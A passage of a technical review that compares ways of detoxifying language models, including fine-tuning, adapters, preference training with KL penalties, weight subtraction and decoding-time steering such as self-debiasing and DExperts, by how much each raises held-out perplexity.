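| 530 billion | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 6.27 | 7.32 | 7.86 | 0.155 | 0.226 |

Self-generated text reduced toxicity more than filtered web text at every model size, with a third as many documents, but it also raised perplexity more. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it lowered toxicity by an additional 0.04 and raised loss by an additional 0.073 nats per token. A half-and-half mixture gave a toxicity of 0.46 and a perplexity of 10.67, a loss gap of 0.047 nats per token. Wang and colleagues describe the mixture as a better trade-off, but its results are roughly what one would expect from interpolating between the two methods.

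Larger models benefited less from fine-tuning, and their perplexity rose more proportionally. Self-generated text added 1.79 points of perplexity to the smallest model and 1.59 to the largest, but in nats the largest model's increase was more than twice the smallest's. With web text it was about 13 times as large, and most of that difference arose between 8.3 and 530 billion parameters. A higher learning rate cannot be the reason, since the researchers used half the usual rate for the largest model. The largest model may have overfitted, because a very large model can memorise a small training set in a few epochs. However, the researchers did only one run per setting and tested no model between 8.3 and 530 billion parameters.

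The benefit for the largest model looks smaller still in human ratings. For each of 300 prompts, five people rated the continuation that Perspective API scored as the most toxic of 25. Training on self-generated text lowered the average rating from 0.42 to 0.32 for the smallest model, but only from 0.42 to 0.38 for the largest. Training the largest model on web text lowered it to 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

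Fine-tuning on harmless text does not always reduce toxicity. Toxicity rose slightly after fine-tuning on non-toxic comments or on text that the model wrote following a sentence promising no rude language. Beniwal and colleagues found a larger increase in Aya Expanse 8B, whose average toxicity score on toxic test prompts rose from 23.3 to 33.4 out of 100 after fine-tuning on 300 neutral Chinese sentences. Fine-tuning on all seven languages at once raised perplexity overall.

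### Training for longer, and training fewer weights

Wang and colleagues also measured the toxicity and perplexity of the 530-billion-parameter model after one, three and five epochs. At first, toxicity fell steeply while perplexity barely changed. Later, toxicity fell more slowly, especially with web text, and further training mostly raised perplexity. With self-generated text, training for five epochs instead of three lowered toxicity from 0.46 to 0.44 but raised perplexity from 7.86 to 9.63, which nearly doubled the loss gap to 0.429. Doubling the number of documents while keeping to three epochs gave a toxicity of 0.45 and a perplexity of 7.92, so adding new text raised perplexity far less than repeating the same text.

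There is a mathematical reason to expect the first steps to be cheap. If training moves the weights by a small amount $\delta$, the loss gap is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where $g$ is the slope of the held-out loss at the original weights and $H$ is its curvature. Pretraining pushes $g$ towards zero, which leaves mainly the second term, and that term quadruples when the distance doubles. Pretraining does not minimise toxicity, so toxicity can fall in proportion to the distance from the start. The approximation fails for large changes, and $g$ is never exactly zero. Still, it is a good reason to save several checkpoints during detoxification and compare them, since the last one may have given up much more perplexity for very little extra safety.

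Another way to limit the damage is to train fewer weights. An adapter is a pair of small layers that a developer inserts into each layer of the model and trains while the original weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues trained adapters in their two largest models until toxicity was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. In the 530-billion-parameter model, this cut the loss gap from 0.155 to 0.065 with web text and from 0.226 to 0.141 with self-generated text. In the 8.3-billion-parameter model, the gap fell from 0.033 to 0.016 with web text but hardly changed with self-generated text. Adapters had no clear advantage in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

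Some of this gain may come from when training stopped. The researchers stopped each adapter run when it reached the target toxicity, but ran ordinary fine-tuning for three epochs regardless. The flattening curve suggests that the fully fine-tuned model came close to its final toxicity before training ended. If so, an earlier checkpoint would have had a smaller gap too.

Prefix tuning trains a set of vectors that the model processes before the text. It reduced toxicity less than adapters did, and longer prefixes raised perplexity.

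### Text that is easy to predict can still do damage

Wang and colleagues found that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the self-generated text raised held-out perplexity more than training it on the web documents. This happened even though the original model already predicted the self-generated text better, with a perplexity of 5.98 compared with 7.93 on the web documents.

The way the model generated the text may explain this. Wang and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps the most probable tokens that together make up 90 percent of the probability and discards the rest. People do use the discarded tokens, and a model trained on text without them learns to expect them less. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in human text come from this discarded tail, and the original model correctly gives the tail 10 percent of its probability. If training cuts this to 2 percent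 and the other tokens share the difference in proportion, the loss changes by

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.10}{0.02} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.90}{0.98} \approx 0.084$$

nats per token. The measured gap was 0.095. The real cause may be a mixture of things, since the text that the model wrote without prompts also had less varied wording than web documents.

When Wang and colleagues trained the 126-million-parameter model on text from the 1.3-billion-parameter model instead of its own, its perplexity rose to 18.76 rather than 19.55. This reduced the loss gap from 0.096 to 0.055, but toxicity fell slightly less, to 0.41 instead of 0.39. They report that the larger model's text was closer to the pretraining data.

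The study has no control run on self-generated text without the toxicity filter, which would show how much of the damage comes from the sampling. Lu and colleagues ran something similar when they fine-tuned several models on plain text from GPT-2 XL. On prompts about the groups covered by their toxic training data, this lowered the toxicity probability of Falcon-7B, an open model, from 0.60 to 0.46 as scored by Detoxify. Their detoxifying text lowered it to 0.33, so about half the reduction came from simply training on GPT-2 XL's writing. For LLaMA2-7B, the plain text barely changed the probability (0.58 to 0.57), while the detoxifying text lowered it to 0.29.

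### Using the perplexity of safety data as a forecast

Recent papers nevertheless use the perplexity of safety data under the original model to predict how much training on the data will damage the model. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare ways of restoring safety in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In the paper's method, the model writes its own safety data after being told that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. On Qwen3-1.7B, these data had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples written with a larger model's help.

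Their analysis also explains why such figures can mislead. If $q$ is the distribution that the training responses come from, the original model's average total loss on them splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\ln p_{\text{original}}(y)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}\right)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is how unpredictable the responses would be even to a perfect predictor. Only the second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures a mismatch with the model's own distribution. Low perplexity can also mean the data are monotonous. For instance, nucleus sampling at 90 percent lowers the perplexity of a model's text but moves it away from the model's distribution, by up to $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ nats per token.

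The forecast worked on one of Lee and colleagues' models and failed on another. They measured side cost as average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science. For Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy fell from 45.0 percent to 44.0 percent with the model's own data and to 41.7 percent with STAR-1. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy went from 64.9 percent to 64.4 percent with its own data and to 65.0 percent with STAR-1, despite the large difference in perplexity. Data from an unsuitable source can still harm this model, which lost 22.6 percentage points after training on safety data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size.

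Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, instead use perplexity to predict how quickly a model loses its safety training during later fine-tuning on harmless instructions. They used the original model to measure the perplexity of the safety-trained model's responses to harmful prompts. Higher perplexity correlated with greater later loss of safety, with coefficients of 0.49 to 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset but only 0.28 when they pooled all the results. Below a perplexity of about 3, further reductions brought little improvement.

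Large differences in perplexity could also correspond to small differences in forgetting. Mistral-7B trained on fixed refusals had a perplexity of 30.0 on this measure, and its rate of harmful responses later rose from 24 to 87 percent. With varied refusals that explained the harm, perplexity was 2.8 and the rate rose from 11 to 70 percent. The second model was safer at both points, but its rate rose almost as much. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the measure to screen safety data, not to replace direct safety tests. Similarly, perplexity on the training data can help a developer choose which runs to try, but measuring the side cost still requires the loss gap on held-out human text.

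### Preference training and its KL penalty

Most chat models go through two stages after pretraining. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with example answers. Preference training then uses people's judgments about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

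A model that pursued the score alone could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier version of the model, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains. The penalty is a KL divergence:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{prompts}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{changed}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{changed}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

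Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer that the changed model wrote. The loss gap looks similar:

$$\Delta L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{p_{\text{changed}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}\right]$$

The penalty and the loss gap put the two models in opposite places in the fraction and average over different text. The penalty averages over the changed model's own answers, so text the model has stopped writing barely affects it. The loss gap averages over what people write, including text the model would no longer write.

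A small penalty does not limit how large the loss gap can be. Suppose that 1 percent of the tokens in some human text are slang and that the original model gives slang exactly 1 percent of its probability. If preference training cuts slang's probability to one in a million and shares the rest among the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, the penalty is about 0.010 nats per token and the loss gap is 0.082. If training cuts it to one in a billion, the penalty stays at about 0.010 but the loss gap grows to 0.151.

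Developers calculate the penalty on requests that users might make, so it doesn't measure how the model changes on text such as court reports or forum threads. If the fixed version is the model after instruction tuning, as in InstructGPT, the penalty also excludes any loss in performance from that tuning.

Reversing the direction of the penalty brings it closer to the loss gap. Lee and colleagues applied this to harmless prompts, penalising the changed model for giving low probability to tokens the original model might have written. On Qwen3-0.6B, average reasoning accuracy rose from 44.0 to 45.5 percent, and the average of the rates of harmful responses and needless refusals fell from 29.7 to 26.4 percent. But this penalty averages over the original model's answers, so it would still miss a drop in probability on kinds of human writing that the original model never produces in a chat.

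Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and the sampling. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{changed}}(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{changed}}(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. If training halves the probability of both answers, the value does not change, so DPO can make even the preferred answers less probable. It contains no term for any other text.

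DPO can be a fairly light intervention. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and others found that DPO left the components of GPT-2 that promote toxic words in place and made the model bypass them.

### Mixing pretraining text back in

OpenAI met the side cost of preference training early. When it trained the InstructGPT models, published in 2022, PPO lowered their scores on several public language tests. The company responded by adding pretraining text to the objective:

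$$\text{objective} = \text{reward} - \beta\cdot\text{penalty} + \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining text}}\left[\ln p_{\text{changed}}(x)\right]$$

The last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary documents well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Unlike the KL penalty, it acts directly on the loss on human text. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that adding this term reduced the drop in public test scores without making people like the answers less.

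The method also affects how to interpret a later perplexity check. Training held down the loss on text from the same corpus, so a small gap on that corpus is expected. A researcher testing such a model should add text that the mixture did not cover, such as dialect or recent web pages.

### How chat models predict web text

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured the perplexity of chat models and the base models they were built from. They compared Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2 with Meta's Llama 2, and an RLHF version of OLMo, an open model, with the base version. They used nine collections of text, including C4, Wikipedia, research papers, recent BBC news and conversations with chat assistants.

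The chat models had higher perplexity than the base models on every collection. This was expected on web pages, but the assistant conversations resemble the text that chat training aims at, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain the whole gap. To test whether the damage was superficial, the researchers briefly fine-tuned every base and chat model on training text from each collection. The chat models generally remained worse, though longer training might have closed the gap.

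The same chat models had lower perplexity on their own writing than the base models had on theirs. The chat models gave the most likely next token in their own writing an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human text, their predictions were, if anything, slightly less certain than those of base models. Li, Shi and colleagues think that a model needs to make its own future text predictable to write long, coherent answers, and that it does so by reusing stock passages. When a chat model answered the same prompt 100 times, its most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60 of the answers.

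If they are right, some of the loss gap comes from training a model to be a good assistant and would remain without safety training. The comparison cannot separate the effects of helpfulness and safety training, because all the chat models were trained for both together. Separating them would require an otherwise identical model trained with the same method on preferences about helpfulness alone.

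*BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat had a perplexity more than 4 points higher than its base model's, and that a DPO version of OLMo-7B was nearly 3 points higher than its base. These rises cannot be converted into loss gaps without the base models' perplexities. The Llama chat model was worse on average, including on source attributions and archival formatting, but it predicted conversational phrases and many features of narrative style better than the base model did.

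*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests that each stage of training after the base model adds to the damage. It asked models to produce random answers with specified probabilities and measured how far the results were from the target, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. For OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage, the distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining on code did no such damage in another model family, so it is a useful control for the effect of further training in general. The task is quite different from predicting web text, but the same OLMo 2 checkpoints would make it easy to measure held-out loss after each stage.

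Preference-trained models can even have lower perplexity than comparable models if the test text suits them. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), a 135-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 25.1 on WikiText-103 after PPO, compared with 34.3 for the public instruction-tuned version of the same model. But the PPO model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on domain-specific examples, which probably explains the difference. Comparing the model just before and just after PPO would isolate the effect of PPO.

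### Editing weights by subtraction

A developer can also change the weights by arithmetic. Ilharco and others proposed the method in 2023 under the name task arithmetic. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, subtracts the original weights from the toxic copy's to get a "task vector", and then moves the original model in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{detoxified}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \lambda\left(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{original}}\right)$$

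$\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ for the strength of the edit. The vector contains everything the copy learned from the toxic text, including its topics, usual length and informal spelling. Subtracting it can therefore make the model worse at predicting harmless text with the same features.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on several models and found that a strength suitable for one could severely degrade another's output. At a strength of $\lambda = 0.14$, output perplexity rose from 17.3 to 25.8 for OPT-6.7B, from 8.6 to 72.8 for LLaMA2-7B and from 10.7 to 275.5 for Falcon-7B. Even after they tuned the strength for each model, the benefits varied widely. The toxicity probability of OPT-6.7B fell from 0.78 to 0.58, while that of LLaMA2-7B stayed at 0.58.

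UniDetox makes the same edit indirectly. To a first approximation, training on its synthetic text moves the weights opposite to the task vector. The text also works on models with other architectures, to which the task vector can't be applied.

All these perplexities are output perplexities, scored by LLaMA2-7B. A value of 275 almost certainly means the model is broken, but a modest value is little evidence about held-out loss. For an edit with a strength setting $\lambda$, measuring toxicity and held-out loss at several values of $\lambda$ is more informative. The loss gap should probably grow roughly with the square of $\lambda$ while the edit is small, by the curvature argument above.

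### Training on perplexity itself

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, made perplexity part of the training objective. For each harmless sentence, an uncensored language model writes several non-toxic paraphrases and several toxic ones. Training then maximises the logarithm of

$$J = \frac{\sum_{x\in P}s(x)}{\sum_{x\in P}s(x)+\alpha\sum_{x\in N}s(x)},\qquad s(x)=e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}$$

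where $P$ and $N$ are the non-toxic and toxic paraphrases, $\phi(x)$ is the perplexity of a sentence, $c$ is the average perplexity of the non-toxic paraphrases, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the toxic ones. (A scaling constant in the published formula cancels out.) The objective draws the non-toxic perplexities together and pushes the toxic ones away from them.

On Mistral-7B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 33.1 to 4.3 percent, as judged by a hate-speech classifier. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by only 0.07, from 7.20 to 7.27, a loss gap of 0.010. Klein and Nabi conclude that fluency is largely unaffected. But they also measured perplexity on their own validation sentences, and it rose much more:

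| Test text | Original perplexity | Detoxified perplexity | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 7.20 | 7.27 | 0.010 |
| Non-toxic sentences | 3.03 | 3.59 | 0.170 |
| Toxic sentences | 5.04 | 7.94 | 0.454 |

The gap on non-toxic sentences, which is the side cost, is 17 times the gap on WikiText-2. Anyone who saw only the WikiText-2 result would conclude that the method had almost no side cost.

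The formula may explain this. It depends only on differences between perplexities, so adding a point to all of them leaves $J$ unchanged. Nothing in the objective keeps the non-toxic perplexities low. One remedy would be to add the ordinary training loss on harmless text, as InstructGPT did with pretraining documents.

Klein and Nabi found that training on either half of the data alone failed. When they trained only to make toxic sentences less probable, the model wrote only sequences of single characters, so toxicity fell to zero. Training only to make non-toxic sentences more probable raised toxicity from 33 to 65 percent, because the model copied more of the toxic prompts.

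They also trained Mistral-7B with the main preference methods. The share of toxic continuations was 7.4 percent after DPO, 13.9 percent after PPO and 28.3 percent after SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model. Their own method did better than all three, but they published no held-out perplexity for the other models, so the comparison does not show which method removes the most toxicity for a given loss gap.

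## Changing probabilities or activations during generation

Some detoxification methods act during generation and don't change the model's weights. At each step they lower the probabilities of unwanted tokens or alter the activations, the internal values from which the model calculates those probabilities. These methods need little or no training of the main model, and a developer can adjust their strength or switch them off at any time.

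### Scoring with the mechanism switched on

Because the weights stay the same, scoring held-out text in the usual way gives a loss gap of exactly zero, however much the method changes the output users see. The researcher has to apply the method at every position of the held-out text and record the altered probability of the actual next token.

Most methods that act on probabilities fit one formula. They multiply the original probability of each candidate token $v$ by a factor $w_t(v)$, then divide by the sum so that the results add up to one:

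$$p_{\text{changed}}(v) = \frac{p_{\text{original}}(v)\,w_t(v)}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_u p_{\text{original}}(u)\,w_t(u)$$

The loss gap follows directly:

$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ln Z_t-\ln w_t(x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token the human writer used. Suppressing that token raises the loss, while suppressing its competitors lowers the loss a little by reducing $Z_t$. Forgetting to divide by $Z_t$ gives numbers that are not probabilities. This error exaggerates the rise in perplexity from a method that only suppresses tokens, and it can hide part of the rise from a method that also promotes them.

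| Method | Factor for candidate token $v$ | Strength setting |
|---|---|---|
| Word banning | 0 if $v$ completes a banned word, otherwise 1 | none |
| Vocabulary shifting | $e^{\beta s(v)}$, where $s(v)$ is high for tokens typical of non-toxic text | $\beta$ |
| Self-debiasing | $e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}$ if a toxic preface makes $v$ more likely, otherwise 1 | $\lambda$ |
| GeDi | $p(\text{non-toxic}\mid\text{text so far},v)^{\omega}$ | $\omega$ |
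| DExperts | $\left(p^{+}(v)/p^{-}(v)\right)^{\alpha}$, from a non-toxic and a toxic model | $\alpha$ |

### Banned words and infinite perplexity

Word banning is the simplest of these methods. Gehman and colleagues gave zero probability to any token that would complete a word on a public list of profanities and slurs. If the held-out text contains one such word, the perplexity formula includes the logarithm of zero, so perplexity is infinite however well the model predicts everything else. Wang and colleagues report infinite perplexity for word banning on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, although its average accuracy on nine tasks stayed at 54.3 percent.

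Replacing the zero with a small number makes the result finite but arbitrary. Suppose one token in 10,000 completes a banned word. If the method multiplies that token's probability by 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.0005 nats per token. If the factor is one in ten billion, the loss rises by 0.0023. Both increases depend on the factor the researcher picked, so neither describes the model. A more informative report gives the frequency of banned words in the test text and the loss gap on all the other tokens, which will be zero or very slightly negative.

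How often banned words appear matters because the lists also contain harmless words. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, point out that the list behind the C4 corpus includes "sex", "nudity" and "tied up". A model that cannot write these words is less useful for health advice or crime reports. Banning also reduced expected maximum toxicity only slightly in Wang and colleagues' test, from 0.57 to 0.54, partly because a model can insult people in ordinary words. Their example is "poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses".

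### Vocabulary shifting and self-debiasing

Vocabulary shifting gives every token a fixed score $s(v)$ and never reduces a probability to zero, so its perplexity is always finite. For small strengths, expanding $\ln Z_t$ gives the approximate loss gap:

$$\Delta L \approx \beta\left(\bar{s}_{\text{model}}-\bar{s}_{\text{text}}\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

The first term compares the average score under the model with the average score of the real tokens. It is close to zero if the original model predicts non-toxic words about as often as people use them. The second term then dominates. It depends on the variance of the scores under the model and grows with the square of the strength. The 2020 check on GPT-2 fits this well. When Gehman and colleagues tripled the strength from 1 to 3, which should raise the loss gap ninefold, it rose about tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.052.

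Fixed scores don't depend on context, so "shoot" gets the same score in a threat and in a report on a film set. Schick and colleagues proposed self-debiasing, which uses the model itself to account for context. The model predicts the next token twice, once normally and once after a preface that describes the text as containing, for example, rude or disrespectful language. For each token $v$, the method subtracts the second probability from the first to get $\Delta(v)$. If $\Delta(v)$ is negative, meaning the preface made the token more likely, the method multiplies the token's normal probability by $e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}$.

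For instance, if a word has a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.12 after the preface, $\Delta$ is −0.10. At $\lambda=10$ the factor is 0.37. At $\lambda=50$ it would be 0.007, but the researchers set a minimum of 0.01 because some probabilities in early tests had rounded to zero, making perplexity infinite. The minimum also prevents any token's loss from rising by more than ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

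They tested GPT-2 XL on the 1,225 prompts of RealToxicityPrompts that most reliably draw toxic text from language models, generating one continuation per prompt. They used Perspective API to assess the continuations for toxicity and WikiText-2 as the held-out text. The loss gaps below are calculated from the published perplexities.

| Method | Toxic continuations | WikiText-2 perplexity | Loss gap |
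|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 17.5 | 0 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=10$ | 45.7% | 17.6 | 0.006 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=50$ | 34.7% | 19.2 | 0.093 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=100$ | 29.5% | 21.4 | 0.201 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 51.5% | 18.8 | 0.072 |
| Further training and self-debiasing, $\lambda=10$ | 40.8% | 18.9 | 0.077 |
| Word banning | 44.5% | not reported | – |

The weakest setting reduced toxicity by 15 percentage points with almost no increase in loss, though because of rounding the true increase could be anywhere between 0 and 0.011 nats per token. Going from $\lambda=50$ to $\lambda=100$ reduced toxicity by another 5 points and added 0.108 nats per token. Further training, at the one setting tested, did worse than weak self-debiasing on both toxicity and perplexity.

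Self-debiasing probably raises perplexity so little because it uses the difference between a word's probabilities with and without the preface. A rare word whose probability rises tenfold after the preface, from 0.0001 to 0.001, has a $\Delta$ of only −0.0009, and even at $\lambda=100$ it keeps 91 percent of its probability. Self-debiasing therefore barely changes the probabilities of rare words. Methods that use ratios of probabilities, such as DExperts, penalise such a word as heavily as a common one whose probability rises by the same factor.

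Human ratings showed no loss of fluency even at the strongest setting. Three raters judged each continuation of 100 prompts. The share they found fluent rose from 83 to 87 percent, and the share they found toxic fell from 39 to 20 percent. So a model can have a loss gap of 0.2 on encyclopedia text and still produce writing that people find as fluent as before.

### GeDi and the strength of steering

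*GeDi* (2020) estimates, for each candidate token, the probability that the text would count as non-toxic if that token came next. To do this with little compute, it trains a second, smaller language model on labelled text with a code for each class. The training loss covers both predicting the text and telling the classes apart. Bayes' rule converts the smaller model's predictions under the two codes into a probability of non-toxicity for every candidate at once, and GeDi raises this probability to the power $\omega$.

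At Xu and colleagues' setting of $\omega=0.3$, the correction is small. Suppose the second model estimates that the text is 50 percent likely to be non-toxic with one candidate and 90 percent likely with the alternatives. The candidate then loses 16 percent of its probability relative to them. At the default of 30, its relative probability falls by a factor of about 45 million, which can add up to 17.6 nats to its loss. If this happened to only one real token in 20, perplexity would rise about 2.4-fold. If it happened to most of them, perplexity would be in the millions, which is why the researchers got nearly infinite values and lowered the strength a hundredfold.

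They therefore measured perplexity on a much weaker version of GeDi than its developers recommend. They say they kept each method's original settings for the rest of the study, so the human raters probably judged text from the recommended version.

Some of this damage is avoidable in principle. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, start from the exact rule that GeDi approximates:

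$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},A)\;\propto\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p(A\mid x_{<t},x_t)$$

$A$ is the event that the finished text is non-toxic, and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. If a method could calculate $p(A\mid\cdot)$ exactly, the factors at successive positions would cancel, leaving a total change in loss for a whole document $x$ of

$$\ln p(A)-\ln p(A\mid x)$$

Suppose 95 percent of what the model writes is non-toxic. The total loss would fall by 0.04 nats on a document that is 99 percent likely to be non-toxic. On a document that a biased classifier rates as only 60 percent likely to be non-toxic, it would rise by 0.46 nats, or 0.0005 per token if the document has a thousand tokens. Even a 95 percent chance of being toxic would raise the loss on a document of that length by only 0.003 nats per token. Gaps of tenths of a nat per token on ordinary web text must therefore come from poor estimates of $p(A\mid\cdot)$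 or from steering harder than the rule requires. Raising the factor to the 30th power steers harder than the rule requires, and the factors no longer cancel.

Calculating $p(A\mid\cdot)$ exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. Yidou-Weng and colleagues approximate it with a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model for which such sums are fast, and use the main model's activations to supply information about the context. This lowered average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015 and made generation 14 percent slower. They also report a 10 to 15 percent reduction in perplexity, but that figure measures how well the hidden Markov model predicts the main model's continuations. It is neither held-out perplexity nor output perplexity, so it doesn't measure the side cost.

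### DExperts

DExperts adjusts the original model's token probabilities using two other models. An "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic text gives each token a probability $p^{+}$, and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text gives it a probability $p^{-}$. DExperts raises the probability of tokens for which $p^{+} > p^{-}$ and lowers the probability of the others.

Liu and colleagues set the strength $\alpha$ to 2. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the ratios $p^{+}/p^{-}$ are 1, 0.5 and 2. Squaring the ratios gives factors of 1, 0.25 and 4. Multiplying the original probabilities by these factors gives 0.6, 0.075 and 0.4, and dividing by their sum, 1.075, gives new probabilities of 0.56, 0.07 and 0.37. The loss rises by 1.46 nats if the human writer used the second token and falls by 1.31 nats if the writer used the third. If the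 tokens occur with the frequencies the original model assigns them, the loss rises by 0.35 nats on average.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to their 1.3-billion-parameter model. They used the model they had fine-tuned on non-toxic web documents as the expert, and trained the anti-expert on 150,000 of the most toxic web documents. The table compares the method with fine-tuning on self-generated text and with their much smaller original model.

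| Model | Toxicity probability | Held-out perplexity | Loss above the original 1.3B model | Mean accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.3 billion parameters | 59% | 10.18 | 0 | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuned on self-generated text | 37% | 11.19 | 0.095 | 54.4% |
| DExperts | 18% | 19.87 | 0.669 | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuned, then DExperts | 14% | 20.21 | 0.686 | 44.9% |
| Original, 126 million parameters | 57% | 17.76 | 0.557 | 46.7% |

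DExperts removed far more toxicity than fine-tuning did, but perplexity rose by 9.69 points and accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points. (These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives 9.47 and 9.4.) The steered model did worse on both measures than an unmodified model with a tenth of the parameters, and it ran at a third of the original speed.

Combining the two methods raised the loss by less than the sum of their separate increases. Fine-tuning alone raised it by 0.095, but fine-tuning the model before applying DExperts raised it by only 0.017 more than DExperts alone. A developer who already accepts the higher perplexity from DExperts can therefore add fine-tuning with little further increase, though it lowered accuracy by another 1.3 points.

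The effect also varies between models. When Lu and colleagues applied DExperts to several larger models, it did poorly on OPT-6.7B and better on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. A strength tuned on one model therefore needs to be retested on the next for both toxicity and held-out loss.

### Why output perplexity looks so much better

Liu and colleagues describe DExperts as preserving fluency, and their results support this. On GPT-2 Large, the method cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.52 to 0.13 and raised output perplexity only from 25.45 to 32.41, a difference of 0.24 nats per token. The variety of word pairs barely changed, and human raters found the text as fluent as GPT-2's. Wang and colleagues' held-out gap of 0.67 is consistent with these results. The two studies used different base models and different experts (Liu and colleagues trained theirs on online comments), and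 output perplexity and held-out perplexity could disagree even if the models were identical.

Output perplexity is averaged over text the steered model generates, so words that steering suppresses drop out of the average. Suppose a method cuts the probability of a group of words that make up 5 percent of human text by a factor of 10,000. Held-out loss rises by 0.41 nats, which raises held-out perplexity by half. But the model's own text now lacks those words, so its perplexity under a second model may stay the same or fall. Suppression also cannot make output perplexity infinite, because the second model still gives every token some probability. GeDi at its recommended strength had an output perplexity of 60 in Liu and colleagues' test, while Xu and colleagues could not get a usable held-out figure at the default strength.

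The way DExperts samples its text widens the difference. Before applying the experts, Liu and colleagues use the 90 percent rule of nucleus sampling to discard all tokens outside the original model's nucleus. Without this step, the experts can promote absurd tokens. If a token has an original probability of one in a million and a ratio of 300, its probability is multiplied by 90,000, giving 0.09 before renormalisation. A dozen such tokens would take about half of the total probability. The nucleus keeps them out of the generated text.

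Held-out scoring cannot use the same restriction to the nucleus, because about one human token in ten lies outside the nucleus of a well-calibrated model. Each of those tokens would have zero probability, which would make perplexity infinite. Wang and colleagues report a finite perplexity, which implies that they scored without this restriction, so their result covers a wider set of tokens than users of DExperts would encounter. The drop in task accuracy also does not show whether generated text gets worse, because such tests mostly compare the probabilities of supplied answers.

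A researcher can separate the two effects by scoring the text twice, first on all tokens and then only at positions where the human token falls inside the original model's nucleus. The second pass renormalises both models' probabilities within that nucleus. If the perplexity gap between the models nearly disappears in the second pass, most of the damage is in tokens that the sampling rule would have removed. The report should also include the share of positions skipped.

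Limited access to a model's probabilities can rule out held-out scoring. Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada, for which OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Those tokens were enough to cut toxicity probability from 0.52 to 0.11, but a token in human-written text has no known probability if it falls outside the top 100, so nobody could calculate a proper loss gap.

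Evaluations of newer methods of this type still tend to rely on output perplexity, the perplexity of the generated text. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, find a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's own representations. They multiply each token's probability by $e^{\beta m(v)}$, where $m(v)$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger for tokens that move the text further onto the non-toxic side. On a set of hostile questions, average toxicity was 0.142, compared with 0.264 for a method that needs a separate reward model, and output perplexity was also lower (6.3 compared with 10.5).

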